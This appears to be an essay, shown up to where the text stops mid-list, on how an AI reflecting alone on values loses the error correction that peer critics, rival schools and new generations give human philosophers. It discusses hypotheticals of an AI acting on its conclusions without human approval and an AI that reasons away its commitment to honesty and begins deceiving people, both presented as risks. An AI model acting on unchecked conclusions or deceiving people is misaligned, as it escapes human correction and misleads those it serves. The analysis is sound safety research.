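# Loss of social error correction when a single AI reflects alone on philosophical questions

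## What reflecting alone means, and what counts as a philosophical error

When philosophers change their minds about what matters or how to argue, other people are usually involved. Critics attack their papers, rival schools reject their starting points, and later generations drop what they find unconvincing. Social correction means that people who do not share a reasoner's commitments find and remove the reasoner's mistakes. An AI system that revises its own values and methods might have to do without it. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how much that would matter. Some expect the AI's early mistakes to persist and grow. Others think a capable AI could criticise itself well enough, or that human philosophers correct each other so poorly that the AI would lose little.

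Suppose a developer tells an AI to work out what it should value and then act on the answer without needing anyone's approval. After long reflection, the AI concludes that only pleasure has value, and that friendship, knowledge and everything else matter only as means to it. It then starts a million copies of itself and asks each to look for a flaw in the argument. They all report that the argument is sound. This is much weaker evidence than the same verdict from a million philosophers of different traditions would be, because the copies all came out of the same training and find the same considerations persuasive. If the original gave too much weight to the simplicity of its theory, every copy very likely did too.

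Reflection means revising one's beliefs, values or methods by reasoning about them. A reasoner reflects alone when it does this without input from any reasoner whose standards formed separately from its own. By this definition, an AI that reflects with a million copies of itself is still reflecting alone, because the copies' standards did not form separately.

### Wrong answers and errors of method

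Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it, including what counts as a good argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* distinguishes an explicit kind, which philosophers pursue as a subject, from an implicit kind that comes with any philosophical practice, because anyone who adopts a method treats it as at least passable. An AI therefore has a metaphilosophy before it asks any question about method, since its training leaves it with habits of argument. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, mentions several ways such habits can differ, including how much weight a reasoner gives to intuitions, how strongly it prefers simple theories over theories that fit the data closely, and how much it trusts judgements about single cases relative to broad principles.

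A mistake in these habits is an error of method, which differs from a wrong answer to one question. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong only because they have never thought about a lie that would save a life. Most people would consider that a wrong answer, and one well-chosen example may be enough to correct it.

In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls proposed that people building a moral theory should set aside any judgement they hold with little confidence. This rule may be an error of method. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a guide to method for political theorists, objects with the case of a person who is certain that the state should protect citizens from terrorism, but who believes less firmly in privacy, limits on detention before trial and the right to a public trial. Under the rule, this person keeps only the first conviction, and the resulting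 theory permits almost any breach of civil rights. If Knight is right, the rule will distort this person's conclusions on every subject where they hold one belief firmly and the competing ones hesitantly. A single counterexample is also unlikely to expose the problem, because the rule excludes counterexamples held with little confidence before they can be weighed. Rawls thought the rule sensible, though, and philosophers often disagree in this way about which methods are mistaken.

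### How one reasoner reaches reflective equilibrium

Rawls's wider method, reflective equilibrium, is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. The name refers to the state a reasoner reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Knight sets out the procedure in seven steps. Condensed a little, and worked through for the question of when lying is wrong, they go like this:

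1. The reasoner gathers judgements made in good conditions, that is, when well informed, calm and without a personal stake. Say these are that it is wrong to lie to a friend to get a loan, and not wrong to lie to a killer who asks where his victim is hiding.
2. It lists the principles that might account for them: "never lie", "lie whenever the overall results are better", and "lie only to prevent serious harm".
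3. It tests each principle against the cases. "Never lie" condemns the lie to the killer, so either the principle or the judgement has to go. The procedure does not dictate which. Suppose the reasoner gives up the principle. "Lie whenever the results are better" then fails too, because it would allow the lie to the friend whenever the loan did slightly more good than the friend's own plans for the money.
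4. It brings in background theories. Perhaps lying is wrong because it robs people of the chance to decide on true information. This supports an exception for the killer, but it also casts doubt on comforting lies to the sick, which the reasoner had thought harmless.
5. It revises the principles or the judgements in response, goes through the tests again, and decides which principle takes priority where two conflict.
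6. It stops when everything fits, and treats the result as provisional.

Philosophers call a reflective equilibrium wide when the reasoner has considered rival principles, arguments and background theories, and narrow when the reasoner has only made its initial opinions consistent.

One reasoner can do all of this, because the judgements, the principles and the decisions about what to revise are all its own. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, finds that most of the literature understands the method as individual, and quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's description of it as "essentially a first-person enterprise". Some theorists do involve the public, as Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did when they revised their theory of disadvantage in response to interviews. But in three of the four accounts that Baderin compares, the philosopher alone reconciles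 the materials, whoever supplied them. The procedure does not need a human either, since Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, ran a formal model of it on a computer.

Someone who reflects alone can still use other people's ideas. Knight illustrates his guide by working out his own view of distributive justice, starting from fifteen candidate principles. Ten of them carry the name of another philosopher, and so do most of the objections he weighs. A language model learns from the same kind of literature, so an AI reflecting alone may know every objection that anyone has written down, but it has nobody else to judge whether it has answered them.

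That gap matters because agreement between principles and judgements does not show that either is sound. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that the method does not rule out a judgement such as "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". Knight replies that sustained exposure to rival principles and arguments is extremely likely to remove such an absurd belief, and that scientific method cannot guarantee to change a determined creationist's mind either. That is a fair reply, but it holds only if the reasoner gives arguments roughly the weight they deserve, and an error of method is a failure to do so.

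The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that a rule of inference is justified when it agrees with the inferences people accept. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) draws on studies of how people reason to argue that plainly invalid rules pass this test. For example, if a gambler believes that a run of tails makes heads more likely and judges every bet accordingly, the rule agrees perfectly with the gambler's judgements even though it is invalid.

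### Who counts as alone

An AI's circumstances can contain more or less criticism from outside. Four situations cover most of what writers on the subject have in mind.

| Situation | Criticism from outside | Reflecting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One instance (a single running copy of a model) | None, beyond the writings it learned from | Yes |
| Many copies of one model | None; more checking, but by the same standards | Yes |
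| Different models trained on similar data | Some, where training gave them different standards | Partly |
| An AI in exchange with humans | The most, while humans can follow the question and answer freely | No |

Copies of an AI may notice some of each other's mistakes, because chance and different instructions lead them to reason differently. They are much less likely to notice a fault in the standard they all use to judge whether a step is sound.

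Different models are the hard case. Bentham's Bulldog proposes comparing their conclusions and trusting them where they converge, because reasoners who track the truth should agree. But Bentham's Bulldog also expects models trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions, and to that extent convergence may only reflect their training data. How independently two models' standards formed has to be measured, and it may vary by topic.

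An AI can be reflecting alone on a question no matter how many people it talks to. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in his own name, gives an example in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). Suppose a very capable AI wants to avoid manipulating people and is unsure whether some way of talking to them would count as manipulation. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it may not be able to just ask them. The situation may be too complicated for any human to understand, there may be no time, or the answer may depend on how the AI phrases the question. In the last case, one phrasing produces a yes and another a no, so choosing between them raises the same question the AI wanted to ask.

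### Why the world rarely corrects a philosopher

The presence of other people matters more in philosophy than in science because a philosopher working alone, unlike a physicist, mostly has no experiments to contend with. According to Knight, a political theorist may reject a confident moral judgement because it conflicts with an attractive principle, but an empirical researcher who dropped a confident observation because it conflicted with a favourite hypothesis would be guilty of misconduct, or something close to it. In reflective equilibrium the data themselves are open to revision, so they are less able to rule out a bad theory.

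Like philosophy, mathematics has no experiments, but a proof can settle a mathematical dispute. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, contrasts this with philosophy's open-ended debate and doubts that individuals working alone can reach justified confidence on many philosophical problems.

Carlsmith compares philosophy with other fields where evidence is scarce. We can't check a forecast about the next decade today, or safely test an argument that a powerful new AI is harmless by waiting to see whether it does harm. But we can grade the same forecaster on shorter-range predictions, or test similar safety arguments on systems where less is at stake. Carlsmith thinks philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets empirical feedback of this kind. We can observe which views philosophers come to agree on, but their agreement doesn't settle whether those views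 are right.

This claim applies to most philosophical questions, but not to every step in answering them. Logic can expose a contradiction, and evidence can refute a factual premise, such as one about whether an animal feels pain. A lack of feedback also does not rule out knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people think they know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age.

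Many philosophical mistakes also do little lasting harm. Carlsmith gives the example of people getting questions of honesty wrong every day. He worries instead about mistakes that could permanently put civilisation on a worse course, which he thinks might include AI decisions about manipulation, settling space and how to govern the world after very advanced AI arrives.

### Three standards of error

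To call the pleasure-valuing AI mistaken, one needs a standard, and there are three to choose from.

The simplest standard is truth, by which a conclusion is an error if it is false. Bentham's Bulldog reasons mainly in these terms, and gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. By this standard, human approval is only evidence that a conclusion is true, and an AI might be right where all of humanity is wrong. If there are no objective truths about what has value, no conclusion about value can be an error in this sense. Contradictions and factual mistakes would still be errors, but a consistent AI that valued only pleasure would have made no mistake, and the absence of critics would not have made it less accurate.

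Carlsmith prefers the standard of "human-like philosophy", which he defines as the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. By this standard, a conclusion is an error if humans would reject it on reflection. He chose the label because he takes seriously the possibility that some questions have no objectively correct answer. One such question may be whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral practice to this case in several ways, and might still care a great deal about extending it in their own way, even if they cannot say what that way is. Teaching an AI to extend the practice in their way would then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

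This standard still applies if there are no objective truths. It arguably matters more in that case, because human reactions would help determine the answer rather than only being evidence of it. An AI could in principle meet the standard without asking anyone, by predicting what people would say. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do this, and thinks the main difficulty is getting them to reason as humans do when they could reason differently. He does not require a perfect match. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty ("schmonesty"), which it extends by slightly different reasoning ("schmilosophy"), might still behave honestly in all the cases that matter.

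One obvious difficulty is deciding which humans to consult. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different philosophies even after reflection, and treats the choice between them as a version of the familiar question of whose wishes an AI should serve. Replying to Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai saw three options: imposing one philosophical tradition on everyone, having AIs somehow reproduce the whole range, or having them strike a compromise. He found none of these acceptable.

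A conclusion could also count as an error if the AI's starting values would reject it. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people. Its earlier self would presumably object. This standard requires neither objective truth nor human agreement, and an AI could apply it alone by consulting an unaltered copy of its earlier self. But it doesn't protect against bad starting values, since an AI that began with cruel values and stayed faithful to them would pass.

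It is also unclear whether a conclusion should be judged by the AI's starting values before or after it has heard the arguments. Rawls allowed that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice, and a convert's new beliefs often would have appalled the person they used to be. If the test is instead whether the earlier self would accept the conclusion after hearing all the arguments, the order of the arguments may decide the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls conceded that the course of reflection can affect which principles a person settles on. The same AI might then have ended up valuing only pleasure or valuing friendship for its own sake, depending on which argument it met first, and either outcome would have passed the test. If there are no objective truths, the AI would have no basis in its own outlook for calling one of those outcomes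 the mistake.

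## How criticism, rival schools and new generations correct philosophers

A person who reached a conclusion only because the arguments came in a certain order will probably meet someone who heard them in a different order. Their disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider. Human philosophers get this kind of help mainly from colleagues who look for faults in their arguments, rival schools that question their assumptions, and younger philosophers who choose which of their views to keep. Writers disagree about how much this achieves, but all three groups can find mistakes that a philosopher would have trouble finding alone.

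### Why people miss their own mistakes

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with each other. A speaker can save effort by offering the first plausible argument that comes to mind and waiting for objections, but a listener has to be more careful, because accepting a bad argument may lead to a bad decision. If this is right, we would expect people to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

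Mercier tested the prediction with Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. A typical problem described a shop that sells apples, none of them organic, and asked what follows about the shop's fruit. It follows that some of the fruit is not organic, but not that none of it is. The participants then judged answers and reasons attributed to other people. For one problem, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's own argument as someone else's. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong, so they were not just being hostile to strangers.

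These participants could spot the mistake, but did so only when they thought the argument was someone else's. A colleague can therefore help even if they are no cleverer than the author and have the same standards. However, the problems had correct answers that the participants could recognise when they checked carefully. Someone with faulty standards may approve the same bad argument whoever they think wrote it.

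John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because experience needs interpreting. He thought that people who know only their own side of a question do not know even that side well, since they cannot say what is wrong with the alternatives. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, rather than only from their own teachers, because believers will present them in their most persuasive form. Where an important truth has no real opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. An imaginary opponent, however, can raise only the objections that occur to the person imagining it.

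In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper claims that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of scientists and cannot come from individual scientists trying to be objective (passage reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016). A scientist may be completely convinced of a theory, but he says this only encourages competitors to attack it.

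Popper supports the claim by imagining that Robinson Crusoe builds laboratories and an observatory on his island, writes many papers, and arrives at the same theories as scientists elsewhere. Popper denies that this would be science, and thinks the match would be close to a miracle. Nobody except Crusoe can check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his particular history, and he never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it.

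Popper's example of reaction time shows how someone working alone can miss a constant error. Astronomers used to record the moment a star crossed a wire in the telescope, and each observer tended to be early or late by a fairly constant amount. In 1796 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose times ran about eight tenths of a second behind his own. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared experienced observers and found that they differed from each other as well. Popper grants that Crusoe might notice a change in his reaction time. But if Crusoe is always late by the same amount, his observations will agree with each other, and he may never suspect anything. Errors of method are often hard to notice for the same reason. A philosopher who always gives too much weight to simplicity will reach conclusions that are consistent with each other.

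Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, reads Popper as allowing that Crusoe's solitary research could be worthwhile for a short time before it became no better than soothsaying. That seems too harsh, because Crusoe can still run experiments and will see many of his predictions fail without anyone's help. A philosopher alone on the same island would see few such failures, so Popper's argument is arguably stronger for philosophy than for the science he had in mind.

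Jarvie quotes a second passage about Crusoe, in which Popper says that someone marooned in early childhood might learn to cope with many situations but would never invent language or the art of argument. An adult castaway is therefore better off, because he has already learned from other people how to criticise an idea.

### Criticism from peers

The German mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege spent more than twenty years trying to show that arithmetic is a part of logic. He published a new logical notation in 1879, an informal defence of the project in 1884, and the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. In that book he set out to derive the truths of arithmetic from a few axioms without leaving any gaps. One axiom, Basic Law V, concerned what he called the extensions of concepts, which are roughly classes. It says that two conditions F and G pick out the same class exactly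 when the same things satisfy both:

{x : Fx} = {x : Gx} if and only if, for every x, Fx holds just when Gx does.

In Frege's system, every condition has an extension, which is the class of all and only the things that satisfy it.

On 16 June 1902 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege. He praised Frege's work and then mentioned one difficulty. Some conditions are about classes themselves, and one of them is the condition of not being a member of oneself. Most classes satisfy it, since the class of teaspoons, for example, is not a teaspoon. Let R be the class of all classes that satisfy this condition, and ask whether R is a member of itself:

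1. If R is a member of itself, then it must satisfy the condition for membership, so it is not a member of itself.
2. If R is not a member of itself, then it satisfies the condition, so it is a member of itself.

Both answers lead to a contradiction. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so Frege's axioms would prove that 1 + 1 = 3 as well as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Frege replied within a week. He pointed out a flaw in how Russell had first phrased the problem, admitted that the version with classes worked, and said he was surprised and dismayed. The second volume of his book was already in press, so he added an appendix that explained the contradiction and proposed a weaker form of Basic Law V. Later logicians showed that the weaker law also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. Near the end of his life, Frege gave up on deriving arithmetic from logic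 and tried to base it on geometry.

In the foreword to the 1893 volume, Frege named Basic Law V as the one place where he could see room for dispute. He also invited readers to show that his principles led to false conclusions, and predicted that nobody would manage it. Yet he did not find the fault himself in the next nine years, and his project gave him little reason to ask whether a class could belong to itself. Russell found it because he was working on a different problem. Georg Cantor had proved that for every class there is a larger one, and Russell wondered how this could be true of the class of everything. This led him to R in 1901. Ernst Zermelo, a set theorist in Göttingen, found the same contradiction independently at about the same time.

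Russell's letter to Frege is about as good as peer criticism gets, because the two men agreed on what counts as a proof. Frege had accepted a false axiom, but his standards were sound, and by those standards he had to admit the error as soon as he read the letter. Most philosophical criticism cannot force such an admission.

Before 1963, philosophers commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to. That year the American philosopher Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in a three-page paper. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens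 to have ten coins in his own pocket. The objection depends on readers' judgement. Smith's belief was true and he had good reason for it, but almost everyone who hears the story agrees that he did not know.

Someone who has written a definition tends to test it on the ordinary cases that suggested it, and in ordinary cases justified true beliefs usually are knowledge. It took Gettier, who wanted the definition to fail, to construct a case in which a justified belief was true by luck. Levy and Alfano add in *Knowledge From Vice* that many replies to Gettier pushed the field in a new direction by implying that whether someone knows something can depend on things outside that person's head.

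Philosophers sometimes give up their own theories after criticism. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, wanted to distinguish real causal processes from things that only look like them. A beam of light from a rotating lamp is a causal process, but the spot it throws on a wall is not. Salmon's test, which he called "mark transmission", was whether a change made at one point persists. A red filter in the beam colours all the light beyond it, whereas a piece of red glass held against the wall colours the spot only while it passes. Philip Kitcher produced counterexamples. Shadows, for instance, should fail the test, but a moving car's shadow changes shape and stays changed if a passenger puts a flag out of the window. Salmon abandoned the account in 1994 and adopted one based on conserved quantities such as energy.

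Kitcher had a motive to criticize Salmon, because he defended a rival theory on which explaining something means fitting it into a unified pattern rather than finding its causes. Such criticism probably works more often than published cases like Salmon's suggest, because few journals would publish a paper that only withdraws an earlier claim, and philosophers who lose faith in a project more often just stop working on it.

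### Rival schools

Colleagues in the same school can miss a mistake for the same reason the author missed it. The logical positivists, who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that a sentence makes a factual claim only if some possible observation could count for or against it. They exempted logic and mathematics, which they regarded as true by virtue of meaning. This verification principle implied that claims in metaphysics, theology and much of ethics are neither true nor false. Because the principle told philosophers which questions to drop, it was a very large error of method if it was wrong.

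The verification principle was also hard to challenge from inside. If a metaphysician protested that sentences about God or the soul obviously mean something, a positivist could apply the principle and dismiss the protest as a confusion about language, because no observation would settle it. This resembles the trouble with Rawls's rule about hesitant judgements, since in both cases people who use the method throw out evidence against it before weighing it.

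Critics attacked the principle on several grounds:

- It excluded too much. Scientific laws cover unlimited numbers of cases, and no finite set of observations can verify them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper made this asymmetry the basis of his own theory of science, because one genuine counterexample can still refute a law.
- It then admitted too much. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed in 1936 that a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply without it. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this lets in any nonsense. Combine "the Absolute is lazy" with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", and it follows that this is white. Ayer tightened the definition in 1946, and in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version was hardly any stricter.
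- It seemed to condemn itself, since no observation could verify the principle and it did not look true by virtue of meaning either. Ayer answered that it was a definition. But in that case a metaphysician could simply decline to adopt it.
- The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can draw a sharp line between sentences that are true by virtue of meaning and sentences that are true because of how the world is. He also argued that observations test whole bodies of theory, so that single sentences do not have observations of their own. Without those two assumptions it is hard even to state the principle.

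The school made some of these criticisms itself. Carl Hempel, a sympathiser, catalogued the failed formulations in 1950, and Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, two leading members, had already said in the 1930s that hypotheses are tested in groups. But the members hardly questioned the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Quine had studied with Carnap, but he also drew on American pragmatism, which gave him less reason to want such a distinction. In the 1970s, Ayer told the broadcaster Bryan Magee that the movement's main defect was that nearly all of it was false.

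Not every part of this was clearly a correction. Carnap never accepted Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and about 65% of the philosophers who answered a large survey in 2009 accepted the distinction or leaned towards it. The logical positivists' verification principle has far fewer defenders. Rival schools may therefore have corrected the principle, but perhaps not everything the positivists had based it on.

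Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, argues that outsiders matter in such cases because evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Early stone tools, for example, look like evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution if one assumes that people made them to kill animals, but like evidence for the importance of women's gathering if one assumes that people made them to dig up and prepare plants. When everyone in a field makes the same assumption, nobody notices it until someone with a different assumption points it out.

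Disagreement alone does not guarantee that anyone will change their mind, since people can ignore their critics or talk past them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino listed four conditions that a community has to meet if criticism is to do its job:

- Venues. There must be recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and criticism should get roughly as much respect there as original research.
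- Uptake. People must respond to criticism, and the community's views must change over time because of it. Merely putting up with dissenters does not count.
- Shared standards. Critics and defenders must agree on some standards, so that a criticism can be relevant to what the defenders are trying to do.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority. A view should not win because its supporters have money or power, and nobody's objections should go unheard because of who they are. The equality is "tempered" because some people do know more than others about a subject.

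Rival schools can meet the third condition without sharing every standard. Longino argues that partial overlap is enough, and that people can criticise some standards by appealing to others they still have in common. Schools that shared every standard would also share any mistakes in them, while schools that shared none could not give each other a reason to change. The positivists and their critics fit Longino's description fairly well. They disagreed about meaning, but both accepted logic, and several of the most damaging objections were logical ones.

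### New generations

Carnap kept defending his line until he died in 1970. Someone who has argued for a view for forty years has a reputation, students and published work that depend on it. A student new to the debate has none of these, and hears the view and the objections together. New generations can therefore drop views that earlier philosophers could not be argued out of. The physicist Max Planck thought science mostly advances this way, because opponents of a new truth die and younger people grow up with it.

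People do sometimes change their views. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam was famous for changing his mind, and he gave up functionalism, the theory of mind that had made much of his reputation. The best evidence on how common such changes are comes from science.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a research area when a leading figure dies early. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The researchers used an algorithm that matches articles by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the 452 had worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, matched on such things as the scientist's age and the citations of a key paper. Before the deaths, the two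 groups were developing in much the same way.

After the scientist's death, articles by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while articles by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The increase grew over time and after five years offset the collaborators' decline. It was concentrated in influential work, with no increase among the least cited articles and a rise of almost 40% among those in the top 1% by citations. The new articles dealt with central topics in the subfield and mostly did not build on its existing literature.

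The newcomers came largely from other fields, although Azoulay and colleagues had expected competitors within the subfield to take over. The researchers did not find that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. In some areas, particularly close-knit ones, the star's surviving collaborators may have kept discouraging newcomers after the death.

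The results have less to do with age than Planck's remark would suggest. Publications and citations are also an imperfect measure of correction, since a heavily cited new direction may be wrong. But the study suggests that a field can miss good ideas because the people who have them stay away, even when nobody has refused to listen.

Evidence about individual scientists gives Planck less support. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists until 1869. Among the large majority who had accepted evolution by then, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones, but the few still holding out were almost ten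 years older on average than those who had accepted it. The journal's report that age had no influence is therefore a little too simple. It also mentions a study of geologists in which the older ones accepted plate tectonics sooner than the younger ones.

These findings are consistent with Azoulay and colleagues, who note that the claim about age has had little support. Revolutions like Darwin's are rare, and the evidence for them eventually becomes hard for anyone to ignore. In ordinary research, no single discovery compels researchers to change their minds, so it matters more who is willing to enter a field and what they choose to work on. Younger researchers may still be more adventurous here. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, finds that younger authors are more likely to build on new ideas, and that teams with a young first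 author and a more experienced last author do so most often.

New generations mostly copy what they inherit rather than criticise it, and Levy and Alfano argue that this is often a good thing. Cassava, for example, is highly toxic unless it is prepared properly. The Tukanoans of South America scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. A single cook could not easily work out why these steps are needed, because the poisoning is slow and affects only some people. A young cook who questioned the tradition and skipped the two-day wait would save time and notice nothing wrong. Levy and Alfano conclude that habits that look like intellectual vices in one person, such as imitating without understanding, can help a group preserve its knowledge.

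They also describe how the Polar Inuit lost skills such as kayak building after an epidemic in the 1820s, which seems to have killed many of their older members. The survivors badly needed these skills and had related ones, but they did not reinvent them in about forty years. They relearned them around 1862 from a migrating group that still had them. As in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, outsiders supplied what the group lacked.

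### What carries over from science to philosophy

Much of this evidence comes from science, where critics have an advantage that philosophers mostly lack. In the passage that idiolect reproduces, Popper says two things make scientific method public. One is free criticism, which philosophers have too. The other is that scientists avoid talking at cross-purposes by treating experience as an impartial arbiter, by which he means observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

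According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that testing has to stop somewhere, at reports that the research community agrees to accept. He compared their agreement to a jury's verdict, which can be wrong and which a later court can overturn. Philosophers did something similar when they agreed that Gettier's Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But while a scientist who doubts a reported observation can usually repeat the experiment and may get a different result, a philosopher who doubts the verdict on Smith can only think about the case again or ask more people. If those people all learned to think about knowledge in the same way, their agreement adds little evidence.

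So peer criticism probably carries over best where logic can decide the matter, as it did for Frege. It carries over less well where the critic relies on a judgement about a case, because the author can reject the judgement and keep the theory.

Rival schools may matter even more in philosophy than in physics. Physicists who all share a false assumption can still run into an experiment that contradicts it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley both believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, and in 1887 they tried to measure the effect that the Earth's motion through it should have had. They didn't find the effect, so they could tell that something was wrong without hearing it from a rival school. No experiment could have shown the positivists that something was wrong with the verification principle, so they had to hear it from other philosophers or work it out themselves.

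The research on new generations is harder to apply to philosophy. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams. Philosophers, too, mostly work alone. They need no laboratory and little money to enter a new area, so the friends of a dead philosopher have fewer ways to keep newcomers out, though a famous opponent could still put them off. Older philosophers also face less pressure to change their minds than Darwin's contemporaries did, because nothing like the fossil record accumulates against them. Philosophy may therefore depend on new generations more than science does, but the same lack of evidence makes it less certain that the newcomers' views will improve on the old ones.

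Philosophers also use the work of long-dead thinkers to criticize current views, which scientists rarely do. In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the moral philosophy of her time in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. She thought her contemporaries, despite their disagreements, shared a notion of moral obligation that no longer made sense without the belief in a divine lawgiver that had once supported it. Aristotle had written about ethics without that notion, so she could use his work to show that it was optional. Her paper helped revive the study of virtue, which most moral philosophers of her day had neglected. But Aristotle could not raise the objection himself or respond to replies, so a living philosopher had to recognize that his work could be used this way.

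## The case that an AI reflecting alone would lose these corrections

Anscombe could turn Aristotle against her contemporaries because she had come to doubt something they took for granted. An AI reflecting alone would have Aristotle's books too, but nobody to read them by standards other than its own. People who worry about this reason roughly as follows:

1. Other people catch most serious philosophical mistakes, especially errors of method.
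2. An AI reflecting alone has nobody else to catch its mistakes.
3. If the AI's method is faulty, it will use the same faulty method to check the method.
4. The AI may act on its conclusions before anyone can object.
5. Its early errors will therefore persist, and some may grow.

The argument requires only that people tend to miss some of their own serious errors, as Frege missed a false axiom for nine years. The stronger claim, that other people catch most mistakes, is hard to prove. Nobody has counted, and the published record leaves out the flaws that philosophers noticed and fixed before publication.

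Even people who want to preserve human correction don't claim to know exactly how it works. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, lists many ways in which humans are bad at philosophy, but says they have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" over a very long time. One commenter on the piece credits a network of people with different blind spots who point out each other's errors. Another credits technology, which made it easier to live well without slaves and harder for public figures to behave badly unseen. If technology caused most of the progress, an AI without critics would lose less than the argument implies. But technology seems to explain changes in how people behave better than it explains how philosophers come to reject bad arguments.

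An AI reflecting alone has no outside critics by definition. It may know objections that humans have published, but those concern mistakes humans have already made. An AI that reasons far beyond the literature will probably make new mistakes that those objections don't cover.

### Wei Dai's version

Dai's fullest statement of the problem is *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, where he warns that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential. He thinks of philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. He suggests that it may work on any kind of problem but is painfully slow. He doubts how much individuals can achieve alone, even if they spend their whole lives on a problem. Humanity as a whole has worked on some problems for thousands of years without reaching a final solution.

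This doesn't yet show that an AI needs critics. A lone human lacks both time and critics, and Dai does not separate their effects. An AI might do the equivalent of many lifetimes of thinking, which could perhaps make up for the lack of critics.

Dai's account of philosophy as a debate gives a reason to doubt this. People propose arguments, answer them, answer the answers, and try to judge proposed solutions as they go. There may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every dispute. Dai compares philosophy to a "General Turing Machine", an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops, but a general one can go back and change what it has printed. It has solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last output is correct, but an observer can never tell whether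 the current output is the last.

An AI whose conclusions have stopped changing may have found the truth, or it may have run out of arguments that could change its mind. A human philosopher who runs out of arguments usually gets new ones from other people. More time would help a lone AI only if it kept thinking of arguments that are unlikely to occur to it given its present outlook.

Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

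- Proposing. The reasoner comes up with new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and some kinds occur to it more readily than others.
- Evaluating. It judges the ideas and arguments it already has.
- Updating. What it has considered so far changes a hidden state, and this changes how it proposes and evaluates from then on.

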